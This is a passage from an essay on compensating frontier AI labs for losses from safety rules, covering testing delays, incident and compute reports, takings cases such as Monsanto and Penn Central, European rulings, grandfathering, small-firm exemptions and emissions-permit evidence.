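Labs can therefore usually avoid the loss from a failed test when the danger is real, but not when the agency made a mistake or had too few testers. If one delay in four is the agency's fault, a fund that covered only those delays would need an average levy of 0.75 instead of 3, and labs would keep nearly all of their incentive to check their models. If the agency had to pay out of its own budget, it would also have a reason to hire more testers. The two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart, however,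 since a lab with 12 at stake will call every failure a false alarm. Retesting the unchanged model with different examiners would help, but it would lengthen the delay. Compensating labs for delays caused by real flaws that no careful developer could have found would also do little harm to incentives, if an examiner could recognise such flaws.

Even a loss that looks unavoidable may depend on a firm's earlier choices. Kaplow gives the example of land on the likely route of a highway. The owner can't stop the highway but can decide how much to build there, and full compensation encourages buildings that will soon be demolished. Likewise, a lab that knows the agency is slow can avoid promising customers a launch date. This is a reason to compensate labs for less than the full cost of waiting in the agency's queue, but hardly a reason to pay them nothing.

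### Why nobody sells the insurance

One argument against state relief is that private insurance can spread the risk better. Kaplow adds that relief distorts whatever insurance people buy. If the government pays half of every flood loss, owners and their insurers ignore that half, and owners build too much. If it pays half of uninsured losses only, owners buy too little insurance, because for each dollar of loss they insure, they pay the full premium and give up the 50 cents of relief they would otherwise get.

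A lab can't insure itself against a new law. Masur and Nash found no meaningful market for such insurance in the United States. Companies can insure foreign assets against seizure by a government, but those policies don't cover ordinary regulation. Masur and Nash doubt that moral hazard explains the lack of a market, since fixed payouts can control it. They also think that regulated firms know little more than insurers about what governments will do, and that an insurer could spread its risk over many substances, workplace practices and states.

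They attribute the lack of insurance against new rules to the difficulty of setting a price. A car insurer can learn from millions of accidents, but federal agencies issue only about 800 to 1,000 rules a year on all subjects, and one rule is a poor guide to the next. Knowing how an agency regulated carbon monoxide in the 1970s did not help anyone predict how it would treat carbon dioxide. An insurer covering frontier AI would have even less to go on, with only three state laws and one export order against a single company. It would also have few developers across which to spread the risk.

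Wide share ownership is a partial substitute for insurance. But Masur and Nash point out that executives can't spread the risk to their own jobs and may avoid projects that their shareholders would want. The levy on the four labs has an advantage here, because the fund divides the bill after a delay occurs and nobody needs to set the levy's price in advance. Masur and Nash still do not conclude that a missing market obliges the government to step in, and they hope that relief will remain rare.

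### When firms guess wrong

Refusing compensation encourages firms to prepare for a good law, but only if they can foresee what it will require. Adler raises this problem in *Legal Transitions*, while accepting Kaplow's premise that policy should promote people's welfare. Adler imagines a regulator who keeps a list of banned foods and drugs and will revise it later. If the new list will apply to past sales, each firm obeys its own guess about what the list will ban. Even rational firms can guess wrong, because well-informed people draw different conclusions from the same events. Firms may then withdraw products the regulator would have allowed and keep selling ones it will ban. A law that applies only to future sales has drawbacks too, and the regulator has to estimate which drawbacks are greater.

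In the four-lab example, checking for a danger costs a lab 1 and saves it 3 if the law later tests for that danger. A lab with less than a one-in-three chance of guessing the right danger won't pay for the check. Refusing compensation then makes nobody more careful and leaves the cost with the unlucky lab. The case against compensation is therefore much stronger once the government has published its tests, because labs no longer have to guess.

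Adler also worries that the policies may not be comparable at all. If one policy imposes fines on some firms but spares other people injuries, there may be no fact about which result is better overall, and a utilitarian regulator is then free to choose either. Adler admits that this threatens all utilitarian analysis of policy, not only the debate about compensation. He also holds that regulators should rely on their own probability estimates, even if everyone affected would prefer another option given their own beliefs. On that view, the labs' unanimous support for a compensation fund would be useful evidence about its effects but would not settle whether to create one.

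### Michelman's test

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the law professor Frank Michelman proposed comparing two costs. Settlement costs are the time and money it takes to identify the losers, value their losses and arrange payment. Demoralisation costs are the distress of uncompensated losers, plus the work and investment lost when they, and others who fear the same treatment, become discouraged. The compensation itself doesn't count as a cost, because it transfers money from one party to another. Under his test, the government should compensate the losers if settlement costs are lower than demoralisation costs, and otherwise leave the losses uncompensated. If each of the two costs exceeds the reform's net benefit, the government should abandon the reform.

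The testing rule raises the labs' expected payoffs by 12 in total. If settlement costs are 2 and demoralisation costs are 5, compensation is worthwhile and leaves a net gain of 10. If settlement costs are 5 and demoralisation costs are 2, the delayed lab should bear its loss. If both costs were above 12 and nobody outside the labs benefited, the legislature should drop the rule.

It would be easy to identify the real labs that lose, but hard to value their losses, because nobody knows how well a delayed product would have sold. Demoralisation is even harder to estimate. A company doesn't feel distress, so what matters is how its people respond. They might invest less, or keep quiet about a flaw if reporting the last one lost the lab three months of sales. Michelman's test therefore favours compensating labs whose losses follow from honest disclosure, provided the payment doesn't also reward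 them for creating the flaw.

Kaplow accepts that people's dislike of uncompensated losses should count if it is real, but doubts that it would be strong if nobody expected payment and private insurance was better developed. Adler notes that whether this dislike counts also depends on what welfare is. People's dislike of unfair treatment counts directly if they are better off whenever they get what they prefer, but it may not if only objectively good things can make them better off.

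### Paying for support

A legislature may have to compensate the firms that lose from a law because they could otherwise block it. Masur and Nash attribute this argument to the law professor Saul Levmore. If the losing firms are powerful enough, the legislature can only choose between a law with compensation and no law.

Compensating firms can be better for the public than weakening a rule. The lighter testing rule discussed earlier would make the labs 6 better off in total than the full rule, but would raise the public's expected loss by 30. If the labs could block the full rule, the public would be far better off paying them 6 to accept it than settling for the lighter one. Legislators may still prefer to weaken the rule, because a payment to wealthy AI companies would appear in the budget and an increase in risk would not.

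Kaplow has two objections to buying off opponents. First, politicians can use the same method to pass bad laws. Only a good law produces enough benefits to compensate every loser, but politicians tend to pay just the influential ones, so a bad law can still pass. Second, an industry that expects payment whenever it gives up a privilege has more reason to lobby for privileges. A lab that expected to sell its consent to each new safety law would oppose all of them.

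### Making the regulator pay

A regulator that doesn't bear the cost of blocking products may block too many. This is called fiscal illusion, and the standard remedy is to make the government compensate the firm. Kaplow finds the argument incomplete because the regulator doesn't receive the benefits of its decisions either. If it paid all the costs and received none of the benefits, it might regulate too little. Kaplow cites one study that found federal highway funds shifting towards states with lower compensation requirements, which suggests that having to pay does restrain governments, at least in road building.

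*Police-powers, regulatory takings and the efficient compensation of domestic and foreign investors* (Aisbett, Karp and McAusland, 2008) models a compromise in which the government need not pay if it acted to protect the public. In the model, a regulator learns how much harm a project would do and decides whether to shut it down. A court later sees only a rough estimate of that harm. If the estimate is high enough, the court accepts the safety defence and the regulator pays nothing. Otherwise, the regulator pays the firm.

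Suppose an AI model is worth 10 to its developer and 10 to its customers. Blocking it is efficient if it would cause more than 20 of harm. A regulator that counts only half of the developer's profit will block it at any harm above 15. If the regulator must always pay the developer 10 for blocking the model, it counts only 5 of that payment as a benefit to the developer. The payment therefore adds a net cost of 5, which raises the regulator's threshold to the efficient level of 20.

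With a safety defence, the payment has to be larger, because the regulator will sometimes escape it. Aisbett and colleagues prove that the regulator makes the efficient choice if

payment = lost profit ÷ probability that the court rejects the defence when harm exactly equals the project's value.

If that probability is one half, the payment in the example is 20. At a harm of 20, the expected payment is then 10, as before. The court is more likely to accept the defence when the harm is greater, so the regulator blocks the project if the harm is above 20 and holds back if it is below. The formula works no matter how little the regulator cares about the developer's profit. But the regulator will sometimes pay double for a block that was right. The court can't waive the payment in those cases, even though it knows that the regulator has no reason to block a project wrongly, because the threat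 of payment is what deters it from doing so.

The safety defence also reduces wasteful investment. A firm that always gets its lost profit back will invest too much in a risky project. Aisbett and colleagues add that even a payment unrelated to the amount invested is a subsidy that draws too many firms into a risky industry. In their numerical example, the chance of a shutdown is about 10%. Always compensating the firm costs the government about 10% of the firm's profit on average, and the broadest defence lowers that to about 7.5%, so the defence cuts the subsidy by at most a quarter.

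This model suits an order against one product, such as the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 off the market, better than a general duty to test. Under such a scheme, the government would have had to give a court good evidence of the danger or pay Anthropic more than it had lost, which would have given the government good reason to explain the order. Kaplow, too, finds the case for compensation stronger than usual when a government singles out one owner. But the model assumes that the regulator knows the true harm and that the developer can't make its product safer. AI regulators are often unsure of the harm, and the prospect of paying double might deter them from blocking an AI system that could cause a disaster. Developers can usually reduce the danger, so a scheme for AI should pay nothing when a test finds a real flaw that the developer could have fixed.

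### Who should decide

Masur and Nash would have the legislature cap the total amount of relief and leave individual awards to an independent agency, subject to review by the courts. They think elected legislators are best at judging whether fairness or politics calls for relief, but badly placed to decide who gets how much, since every award attracts lobbying. When Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990, it distributed the free permits itself, and power companies lobbied successfully for larger shares.

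An agency that handles claims from many industries would probably be harder for any one of them to capture. A board that dealt only with frontier AI developers would be more vulnerable, because its few applicants would all know more about the technology than it did and could offer its staff better-paid jobs. The agency that runs the safety tests would also be a poor choice, because it would have to rule on whether its own mistakes had caused the delays. A legislature that wanted to compensate labs for false alarms and queues should therefore give the claims to a body that has no part in the testing and also hears claims from other industries.

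## When does the law require compensation for a general rule?

A lab that loses from a safety rule can sue for compensation even if the legislature has set up no fund for it. It will usually fail, because courts in the United States and Europe expect people to bear the costs of general laws and treat compensation as an exception. In the United States, the exception comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A law can "take" property in this sense even if the government never acquires it.

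### A pillar of coal

The leading case for that idea is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). A coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine all the coal beneath it, and the buyers had accepted the risk of damage from mining. Pennsylvania then banned mining that would make houses, streets or public buildings subside. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far". Coal is valuable only if its owner can mine it at a profit, so the ban had nearly the same effect as seizing the coal. The company won because Pennsylvania had offered no payment.

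Holmes had to explain why an earlier Pennsylvania mining law had survived. It required the owners of neighbouring mines each to leave a pillar of coal along their boundary, so that if one owner abandoned a mine and let it fill with water, the two pillars together would protect the miners next door. Holmes said the law protected workers and also "secured an average reciprocity of advantage". Each owner gave up some coal and was protected by the coal the neighbour gave up.

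The testing rule in the four-lab example has the same structure. An owner whose neighbour's mine never flooded lost coal and got nothing back, just as a lab gets nothing back for its testing if there would have been no accident without it. Holmes still counted the pillars as an advantage, because they protected each mine against a flood that might never happen. Average reciprocity is therefore close to an ex ante Pareto improvement, although Holmes did not require proof that every owner expected to gain.

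Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He thought reciprocity mattered when a state acted to benefit a group of owners, such as by draining their land, but not when it protected the public from danger. The U.S. Supreme Court had already let governments forbid the use of a brickyard, a livery stable and a brewery, whose owners got nothing in return except the advantage of living in a civilised community. On this view, the labs' expected gain of 3 is legally irrelevant. A rule that leaves each lab 4.2 worse off and protects only outsiders would be just as safe from challenge.

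### The tower above Grand Central

In the 1970s, New York City's landmarks law kept the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. The owner sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Trans. Co. v. New York City* (1978). The majority admitted that it had no set formula for identifying a taking, but named three factors that matter:

- how much the rule costs the owner
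- how far it upsets definite expectations on which the owner had invested
- what kind of action the government took, since a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a programme that adjusts benefits and burdens for the common good.

The owner could go on using the terminal as it had for 65 years and earn a reasonable return. It could also transfer its unused building rights to other plots nearby, which reduced the loss. The majority compared the loss with the value of the whole site, rejecting the owner's argument that the city had taken all of the airspace above the station.

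The same choice could decide a lab's case. Suppose a company worth 1,000 units loses 12 because a model worth 20 is delayed. The loss is 60% of the model's value but only 1.2% of the company's. The land in *Penn Central* had a clear boundary, but the "whole" is less obvious when a company sells several models that share data, staff and computers.

The owner also complained that the city had singled it out. The majority answered that laws for the general welfare commonly burden some people more than others, and that this one covered more than 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts. It cited a case in which a state had made landowners cut down ornamental cedars because the trees carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. The state did not pay for the value of the standing trees, and the justices had unanimously upheld its decision to protect the orchards.

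Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, pointed out that the city had picked 400 buildings out of more than a million. One company would lose several million dollars a year, but each resident would pay only cents a year if everyone shared the cost. Rehnquist would have excused the city from paying only if the tower had been dangerous or if the restriction had covered so many owners that each benefited from the limits on the others. A testing law that binds every frontier lab has a good claim to both exceptions, so it might not require compensation even under his reasoning. An order against one company's model could rely only on the danger exception.

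### Monsanto's safety data

Rules that require firms to disclose incident reports and test results take information rather than land, so the closest American precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data from safety tests. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. Congress had let the EPA use one company's data when judging a rival's application, and release much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

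The justices agreed that safety data can be property if state law protects them as a trade secret, meaning information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't have it. But an owner who reveals a secret to someone with no duty to keep it loses the right to it. Monsanto had given its data to the government, so its rights depended largely on what the government had promised to do with them. Congress had changed the terms twice, which divided the data into three groups.

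| When Monsanto submitted the data | Terms at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise in the pesticide law, though a general law punished officials for unauthorised disclosure | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data marked as trade secrets, or use them for a rival without consent | Yes |
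| From October 1, 1978 | Limited protection from rivals, and public access to much of the safety data | No |

For the newest data, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Monsanto had known the terms and chosen to submit its data in return for permission to sell. Monsanto objected that the government could not make it surrender property to get that permission. The justices replied that the government may restrict the sale of pesticides, and that Monsanto had kept expanding its research under the new terms. For the oldest data, the Court reasoned that Monsanto had no explicit promise to rely on, and that a company in such a closely watched industry should have foreseen that Congress might come to favour disclosure.

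The government had given an explicit guarantee only in the middle period. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee when it invested, and Congress could not withdraw it from data the EPA already held without paying compensation. The EPA argued that federal law overrode any property rights Missouri had recognised. The justices rejected this argument because a government that could redefine property at will would never have to compensate anyone for taking it.

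Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the majority had drawn the first line in the wrong place. Officials who leaked trade secrets before 1972 risked criminal punishment, and until 1970 the government's policy was to keep such data confidential. Breaking the 1972 promise carried no penalty unless an official meant to defraud. O'Connor saw no reason why a company with good lawyers should trust a promise only if it appeared in the pesticide law itself. If she was right, AI developers could base a claim on general secrecy laws, whereas under the majority's view they need a specific promise about the information they hand over.

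The U.S. Supreme Court held that Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using the data, even where that would be a taking, because a company that can sue the federal government for compensation afterwards cannot get a court order blocking the use. An AI developer whose secret has reached its rivals could therefore recover only what a court estimates the secret would have earned.

### xAI's challenge in California

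Companies have begun to bring such claims against AI laws. In the first prominent case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data on twelve topics. AB 2013 is a transparency law, unlike the safety rules discussed so far, but it raises the same question about secrets. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argued that the quality and uniqueness of its data give it a competitive advantage, and that compulsory disclosure is an uncompensated taking. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague.

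On March 4, 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's finding that xAI was unlikely to succeed on its takings claim "based on the Complaint as pled". The court accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI had described its secrets too abstractly for anyone to tell what it would lose. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The law firm Jones Walker thinks xAI must therefore explain why its position is different.

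The ruling therefore doesn't establish that states may demand any information they like about training. A company would have a better case if it could identify a particular dataset, show that rivals don't know about it and explain what the summary would reveal. Jones Walker also notes that AB 2013 covers systems released before California passed it. Unlike Monsanto after 1978, the developers of those systems could not take the duty into account when they chose their data. But California had never promised them it would leave their data alone. *Monsanto* doesn't settle which of these facts matters more, because it concerned data that a company had already handed to the government.

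California's frontier safety law is less vulnerable to this kind of challenge because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. In April 2026, xAI also asked a court to block Colorado's AI Act, again on constitutional grounds (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

### Paying to rely on a rival's tests

The pesticide law that Monsanto challenged contains a possible model for sharing safety information between AI companies. Under the 1978 version, a company that registered a new active ingredient had exclusive use of its test data for ten years. Later applicants could then use the data if they offered to pay, until fifteen years after the data were first submitted. Other data were available on the same terms from the start. After the fifteen years, the data were free to use.

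Once a later applicant had offered to pay for the data and sent the EPA proof of the offer, the EPA could consider the data, even if the two companies hadn't yet agreed on a price. If they had not agreed within 90 days, either could start binding arbitration, which courts would review only for fraud or misrepresentation. An original submitter that refused to take part lost its claim to payment. Congress wanted to spare companies from repeating expensive research and to help new competitors enter the market. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this as a public purpose, even though rivals benefited most directly.

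Such payments have a clear appeal for incident reports. In the earlier example, all four labs gain if each has one near-accident a year to report. But in a year when only one lab has a near-accident, that lab loses 5 by reporting it, while each of the others gains 4. If each of the other three pays the reporting lab 2, the reporting lab gains 1 overall and the others gain 2 each, so the report is an ex post Pareto improvement for the labs.

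The pesticide scheme works because a later applicant needs the old data to register its own product, so the EPA knows who is using the data. An AI lab could read about a rival's mistake in an incident report, fix the same weakness without citing the report, and deny that it learned anything. An AI law would therefore have to charge every lab that receives the reports, whether or not it finds them useful.

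Test results have a different problem. Two language models of similar size may behave very differently, so a clean result for one is only weak evidence about the other. Toxicity data for one pesticide, by contrast, are evidence about another with the same active ingredient. The scheme fits AI better where companies build products on the same underlying model. A company that adapts a freely downloadable model could pay to rely on someone else's tests of that model and test only its own changes. A set of test questions or a method of attack could also be worth licensing, since a lab can use it on any model.

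Exclusive use would be a mistake for anything urgent. Ten years is longer than the commercial life of any AI model so far, and a lab that learns how attackers can misuse a whole class of models should not be able to keep that information to itself. The useful part of the scheme is that sharing happens before arbitrators settle the price.

Setting the amount of compensation would still be hard. The trial court in Monsanto's case complained that Congress had given arbitrators no guidance on what compensation was fair. The U.S. Supreme Court left the matter open because no arbitration had taken place. Arbitrators can at least start from the cost of running toxicity tests. An incident report may cost a lab little to write but a great deal in lost customers. If rivals had to pay for that loss too, they would be compensating the lab for its own accident.

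### Cream, batteries and nuclear power

European courts have faced the same question without the American case law. The most generous answer came from the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, in *Société des produits laitiers La Fleurette* (1938). The company made a cream substitute and had to stop production when a 1934 law banned such products to protect the dairy industry. Nobody had alleged that its product endangered health. The law did not mention compensation, and the minister of agriculture left the company's claim unanswered for more than four months.

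The judges cancelled that silent refusal and sent the company back to the minister to be paid what it was owed, with interest. The Conseil d'Etat (1938) held that the community should bear the burden because it was created in the general interest and the law didn't require the company to bear it. Long, Weil and colleagues, in *Responsabilité du fait des lois*, class the case under equality before public burdens and "special" damage, meaning damage that falls on one or a few victims. The loss was also grave, because the ban ended a line of business. But the ruling depends on the legislature's silence about who bears the loss, so the French parliament can avoid paying by excluding compensation in the law. The US Congress can't use a statute to exclude compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.

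The EU's highest court declined to adopt a similar principle in a case brought by FIAMM, which made batteries, and Fedon, which made spectacle cases. The World Trade Organization had found that Europe's rules on banana imports broke trade agreements, and let the United States retaliate with higher duties on unrelated European goods, including theirs. The two companies, which had played no part in the banana dispute, sought €10.8 million and €2.3 million in compensation, according to ASIL's *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*.

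A lower court accepted that victims of lawful acts could sometimes claim compensation, but only for damage that was both special and unusual, and it did not think the claimants' damage was unusual. On appeal, the European Court of Justice denied that any such general right existed for legislation, as its press release, *The Community Cannot Be Called Upon to Make Good Damage* (2008), explains. The court found no common tradition among the member states of compensating for lawful acts, least of all legislation. It left room for a claim if a law impairs the very substance of a right to property or to carry on a trade in a disproportionate and intolerable way. But market share, which is most of what an AI lab loses through a delay, is only "a momentary economic position" and not a company's property.

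Germany's case involved much larger sums. In 2002 the country decided to phase out nuclear power and gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce. In 2010 it raised the allowances. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it cancelled the increase and set fixed shutdown dates. The energy companies argued that this amounted to expropriation.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law and held that the allowances were not property in their own right. The presiding judge, quoted in Oeder's *Court backs damage claims over German nuclear exit* (2016), explained that the legislature could treat a disaster in Japan as a reason to protect people in Germany sooner. But some companies had invested in their plants because they legitimately expected to use the extra 2010 allowances. According to the Court's *The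 Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, the law was unconstitutional because it provided nothing for those wasted investments. The judges also objected that the fixed dates would stop some companies from using up their 2002 allowances.

The Federal Constitutional Court gave the legislature until June 2018 to fix this, and in 2020 it found that the legislature had still not done so. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in total. The agreement also ended a separate arbitration that the Swedish state company Vattenfall had brought in Washington.

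### What decided the cases

| Case | Loss | Promise by the state | Danger from the activity | Payment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1922 | Coal that the company could no longer mine at a profit | None | Subsidence | Yes, so the unpaid ban failed |
| Cream substitute, 1938 | A whole product | None | None alleged | Yes |
| Grand Central, 1978 | A planned tower | None | None | No |
| Pesticide data, 1984 | Secrecy | Only from 1972 to 1978 | Pesticides can harm people | Only for data from those years |
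| Batteries, 2008 | Sales in the United States | None | None | No |
| Nuclear plants, 2016 | Early closure | Allowances of 2002 and 2010 | Nuclear accidents | Only in part |

A specific promise is the most reliable ground for a compensation claim. In both the pesticide and nuclear cases, the companies' stronger claims were the ones that rested on terms the state had set and then changed. A legislature that announces its terms early and avoids promises it may want to break will therefore rarely have to pay.

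Danger strengthens the state's case against paying compensation, but it isn't a complete defence. Germany could close its nuclear plants because they were dangerous, but it still had to pay for investments it had encouraged. Holmes gave little weight to the danger from the coal mine because the company could protect people in the house by giving them notice. Brandeis objected that Pennsylvania's legislature and courts knew more about local conditions than judges in Washington. A court would face a similar choice between judging the danger itself and deferring to the legislature if an AI lab claimed that warning users would make a ban on its model unnecessary.

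The number of victims mattered more in France than elsewhere. New York paid nothing to the owners of the few hundred landmarks it burdened, and the battery makers got nothing although they had no part in the dispute that harmed them. Judges take a company's complaint seriously when it bears a burden alone, but outside France it normally also needs a broken promise or a very severe loss to win compensation.

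### A blocked release

A lab whose model fails a safety test because of a real flaw would probably lose a compensation claim in all of these courts. The rule also binds its rivals, the delay leaves the rest of its business intact, and the state is preventing harm. A false alarm would make the claim more sympathetic but perhaps not much stronger, because a test that sometimes errs can still be a reasonable way to protect the public, and the lab benefits from its rivals being tested too.

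The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 had more in common with the French case, because it applied to a single company and, by Anthropic's account, targeted an ability that rival models shared. The comparison is weaker because the government alleged a danger and lifted the order after 18 days. If it had banned the model permanently and never supported the allegation, the loss would have been special and grave. Even then, an American court would have to decide whether to measure the loss against the one model or the whole company.

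The German ruling suggests a different kind of claim. Suppose a government licenses a model for five years and a lab builds a data centre to serve it, but the government withdraws the licence after one year because of new evidence of danger. Even if the withdrawal is right, the lab could have a good claim for the wasted part of its investment. The claim would be much weaker if the lab had only passed a test, with no assurance about how long the result would stand.

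### An incident report or a compute report

A lab that must report an incident can claim compensation only for the trade secrets in the report. If the lab loses 5 units, 2 from revealing technical detail and 3 from bad publicity, a successful claim would recover at most 2. The publicity loss doesn't count because an embarrassing accident isn't a trade secret.

The state's promises also matter here. If a later legislature decided to publish in full the incident reports that California now keeps out of its public records, the labs could compare themselves to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. The promise made to the labs is weaker than the one made to Monsanto, since officials may already share the reports within government. But the labs' position is stronger in another respect. Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell, which the justices treated as a voluntary exchange, whereas a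 lab that reports an accident gets no permission in return.

A report on computing power gives the weakest claim of the three. It costs little to write, every developer above the threshold has to file one, and rivals can learn much less about a model from the size of its training run than from its data or methods. O'Connor distinguished a government's internal use of a secret from its release to the public, and rivals gain nothing from a figure that stays with the regulator. A lab could have a real claim if officials promised to keep an unannounced training run confidential and then disclosed it, but it would have to show that its rivals learned something they could use.

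## Which designs reduce firms' losses without weakening the rule?

Courts will rarely compensate a lab that loses from a general safety rule, so the size of its loss depends mostly on how the legislature writes the rule. Some provisions reduce the loss without reducing safety, by removing waste such as a queue for government testers. Others reduce it by letting the firm be less careful. In the four-lab example, a provision weakens the rule if it leaves the chance of an accident above 2%, the level achieved with full testing.

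### Exempting small firms

A size exemption spares the firms that can least afford fixed compliance costs. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, warns that these firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, because they take fewer precautions and the exemption shifts more of the harmful activity to them. Fines and lawsuits may also deter them less, because a firm with few assets can't pay a large judgment. Kaplow cites evidence that air pollution in the United States worsened because production shifted to small new plants, which inspectors rarely visited.

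Firms may also stay small to remain exempt, as some American companies did to avoid stricter securities reporting. In one version of Kaplow's model, the most productive firms grow past the threshold and comply, the least productive stay below it, and those in between cluster exactly at the threshold. Shrinking to escape the rule can sometimes reduce total harm. Suppose each unit a firm makes causes harm of 2 if the firm is regulated and 3 if it isn't, and the regulated firm makes 10 units. Total harm falls from 20 to 18 if the firm has to shrink to 6 units to escape the rule, but rises to 24 if it only has to shrink to 8. Raising the threshold can therefore help or hurt, and Kaplow finds that high compliance costs don't necessarily justify a more generous exemption.

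An AI developer that stays small may be no safer, because the danger depends more on what its model can do than on how many paying customers it has. A developer could also stop a training run just below the computing threshold and lose little capability. Illinois's law closes one loophole by counting later fine-tuning and other changes towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages.

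Exempting one of the four labs would have the same effect as letting it drop out of a promise to test. The accident risk would be 4% instead of 2%, and if an accident cost outsiders 1,000, their expected loss would rise by 20. A safer rule would exempt small developers only from duties such as the yearly audit and still require the test for any model that might be dangerous.

### Exempting models already on sale

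A law can also spare activities that began before it took effect, which lawyers call grandfathering. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that past compliance makes a new rule less valuable. A factory with an old smoke scrubber already removes some of its pollution. A better scrubber would remove only a little more, but the factory would have to pay the full price for it. The law should let a firm keep its old precaution if

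cost of the new precaution + cost of switching > further reduction in expected harm.

In Shavell's example, an old safety device keeps the risk of a $700,000 accident at 7%. A new device would cost $20,000 and lower the risk to 5%, which saves $14,000 on average, so the firm should keep the old one. If the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would lower the risk to 4%, the average saving is $27,000 and the firm should switch. But if switching costs another $8,000, for instance because the firm has to remove the old device, the total cost is $30,000 and the firm should keep the old device.

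This conflicts with Kaplow's 1986 argument against transition relief. Shavell replies that the argument holds only where firms pay for all the harm they cause, because they can then judge for themselves whether a new device is worthwhile. A regulatory standard removes that choice, so the legislature has to make the exception. Most duties in AI safety laws are standards of this kind.

Suppose a developer tested an AI model carefully before releasing it, and the model still carries a 3% risk of an accident that would cost society 500 in total. A new test, with repairs, would cost 12 and cut the risk to 1%. That would reduce the expected loss by only 10, so the law should leave the model alone. If the developer had never tested the model and the risk were 6%, the same work would reduce the expected loss by 25, and the law should require it. Grandfathering every released model would therefore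 benefit the least careful developers most.

Shavell's argument also applies only to precautions that last. A lab can change the filters and monitoring around a model on its own computers at any time, so stricter rules about these should cover old models too. The case for exempting an old model is stronger when compliance would require retraining it. The case is also strong when people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't recall the copies and fixing the original would protect few people.

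The EU gives developers more time to comply instead of a permanent exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set a deadline of August 2, 2027, for models released before August 2, 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), developers don't have to retrain these models or make them unlearn material where that isn't feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls the grace period sensible because compliance takes a lot of time and effort to plan. The grace period probably reduces safety only slightly, since most developers will have replaced those models by 2027.

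Older "high-risk" systems get more generous treatment. Under the amended Article 111 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), the law covers most of them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Shavell would partly approve, because a firm that is already rebuilding its product can often add a safety feature cheaply. The repairs to the tested model would be worth making if doing them during a planned update reduced their cost from 12 to 4.

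American power plants show the danger of leaving such an exemption open-ended. Plants built before 1970 were exempt from the stricter pollution standards for new ones, and in 2008 many were still running and producing most of the industry's air pollution. A plant lost its exemption only if a major modification significantly increased its pollution, so owners could renovate without installing modern controls. Shavell would have set a time limit or required owners to show that they still needed the exemption.

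A phase-in delays the rule for everyone. If the testing rule starts one generation of models late, each lab loses its expected gain of 3 and outsiders bear the extra risk. The wait can still be worthwhile if the regulator isn't ready. Suppose a shortage of testers would raise a lab's loss per delay from 12 to 30. Each lab would then lose 9.5 on average in exchange for a reduction in risk worth 8, so it would do better to wait. Illinois gives a developer that grows past the state's threshold 90 days before it needs an auditor, which allows time to prepare without a long exemption.

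### What free emissions permits show about compensation

Climate policy offers the best evidence on how much compensation an industry needs. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, the government limits total emissions and makes companies hold a permit for each ton. It can auction the permits or give some away. A free permit doesn't weaken the limit, because a company that pollutes less can sell it and so has the same reason to cut emissions as a company that paid.

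Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky (2009), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, estimated how many free permits the eight hardest-hit industries would need to keep the total value of their profits from 2009 to 2030 unchanged under a limit on emissions. They simulated the American economy as 24 industries whose managers plan ahead and find it costly to install or remove equipment. The limit followed a bill that the House of Representatives had just passed, which required a 17% cut from 2005 levels by 2020 and 42% by 2030.

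Giving these industries less than 14% of all permits for free would be enough to compensate them, because they could recover most of their costs by charging customers more or paying suppliers less. If the government gave them every permit, they would still charge the higher prices. Coal mining profits in 2020 would fall by 35% if companies had to buy all their permits, but rise by 141% if the government gave all of them away.

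Overpaying also hurts everyone else, because the government loses revenue that it could use to cut taxes. Goulder and colleagues estimated that the scheme would lower national output by 0.57% if the government auctioned every permit and cut income taxes, and by 0.79% if it gave every permit away. If it gave the eight industries just enough free permits to protect their profits and auctioned the rest, output would fall by only about 0.62%. The bill never became law, so nobody could test these forecasts.

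Compensation for a lab should be based on what it loses under the rule rather than what it spends. If a lab spends 2 on testing and recovers 1.5 through higher prices, it has lost 0.5, so a payment of 2 would leave it with a profit of 1.5 from the rule.

The method works less well for delays. Goulder and colleagues calculated losses for whole industries, and they acknowledge that this understates the compensation losing firms need if other firms in the same industry gain. They doubt that this matters much for coal, but it matters a great deal for the labs. When one of the four labs is delayed, the average loss is 3 per lab. Paying each lab 3 would compensate three labs that were not delayed and leave the delayed lab 9 short.

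### Confidential reports

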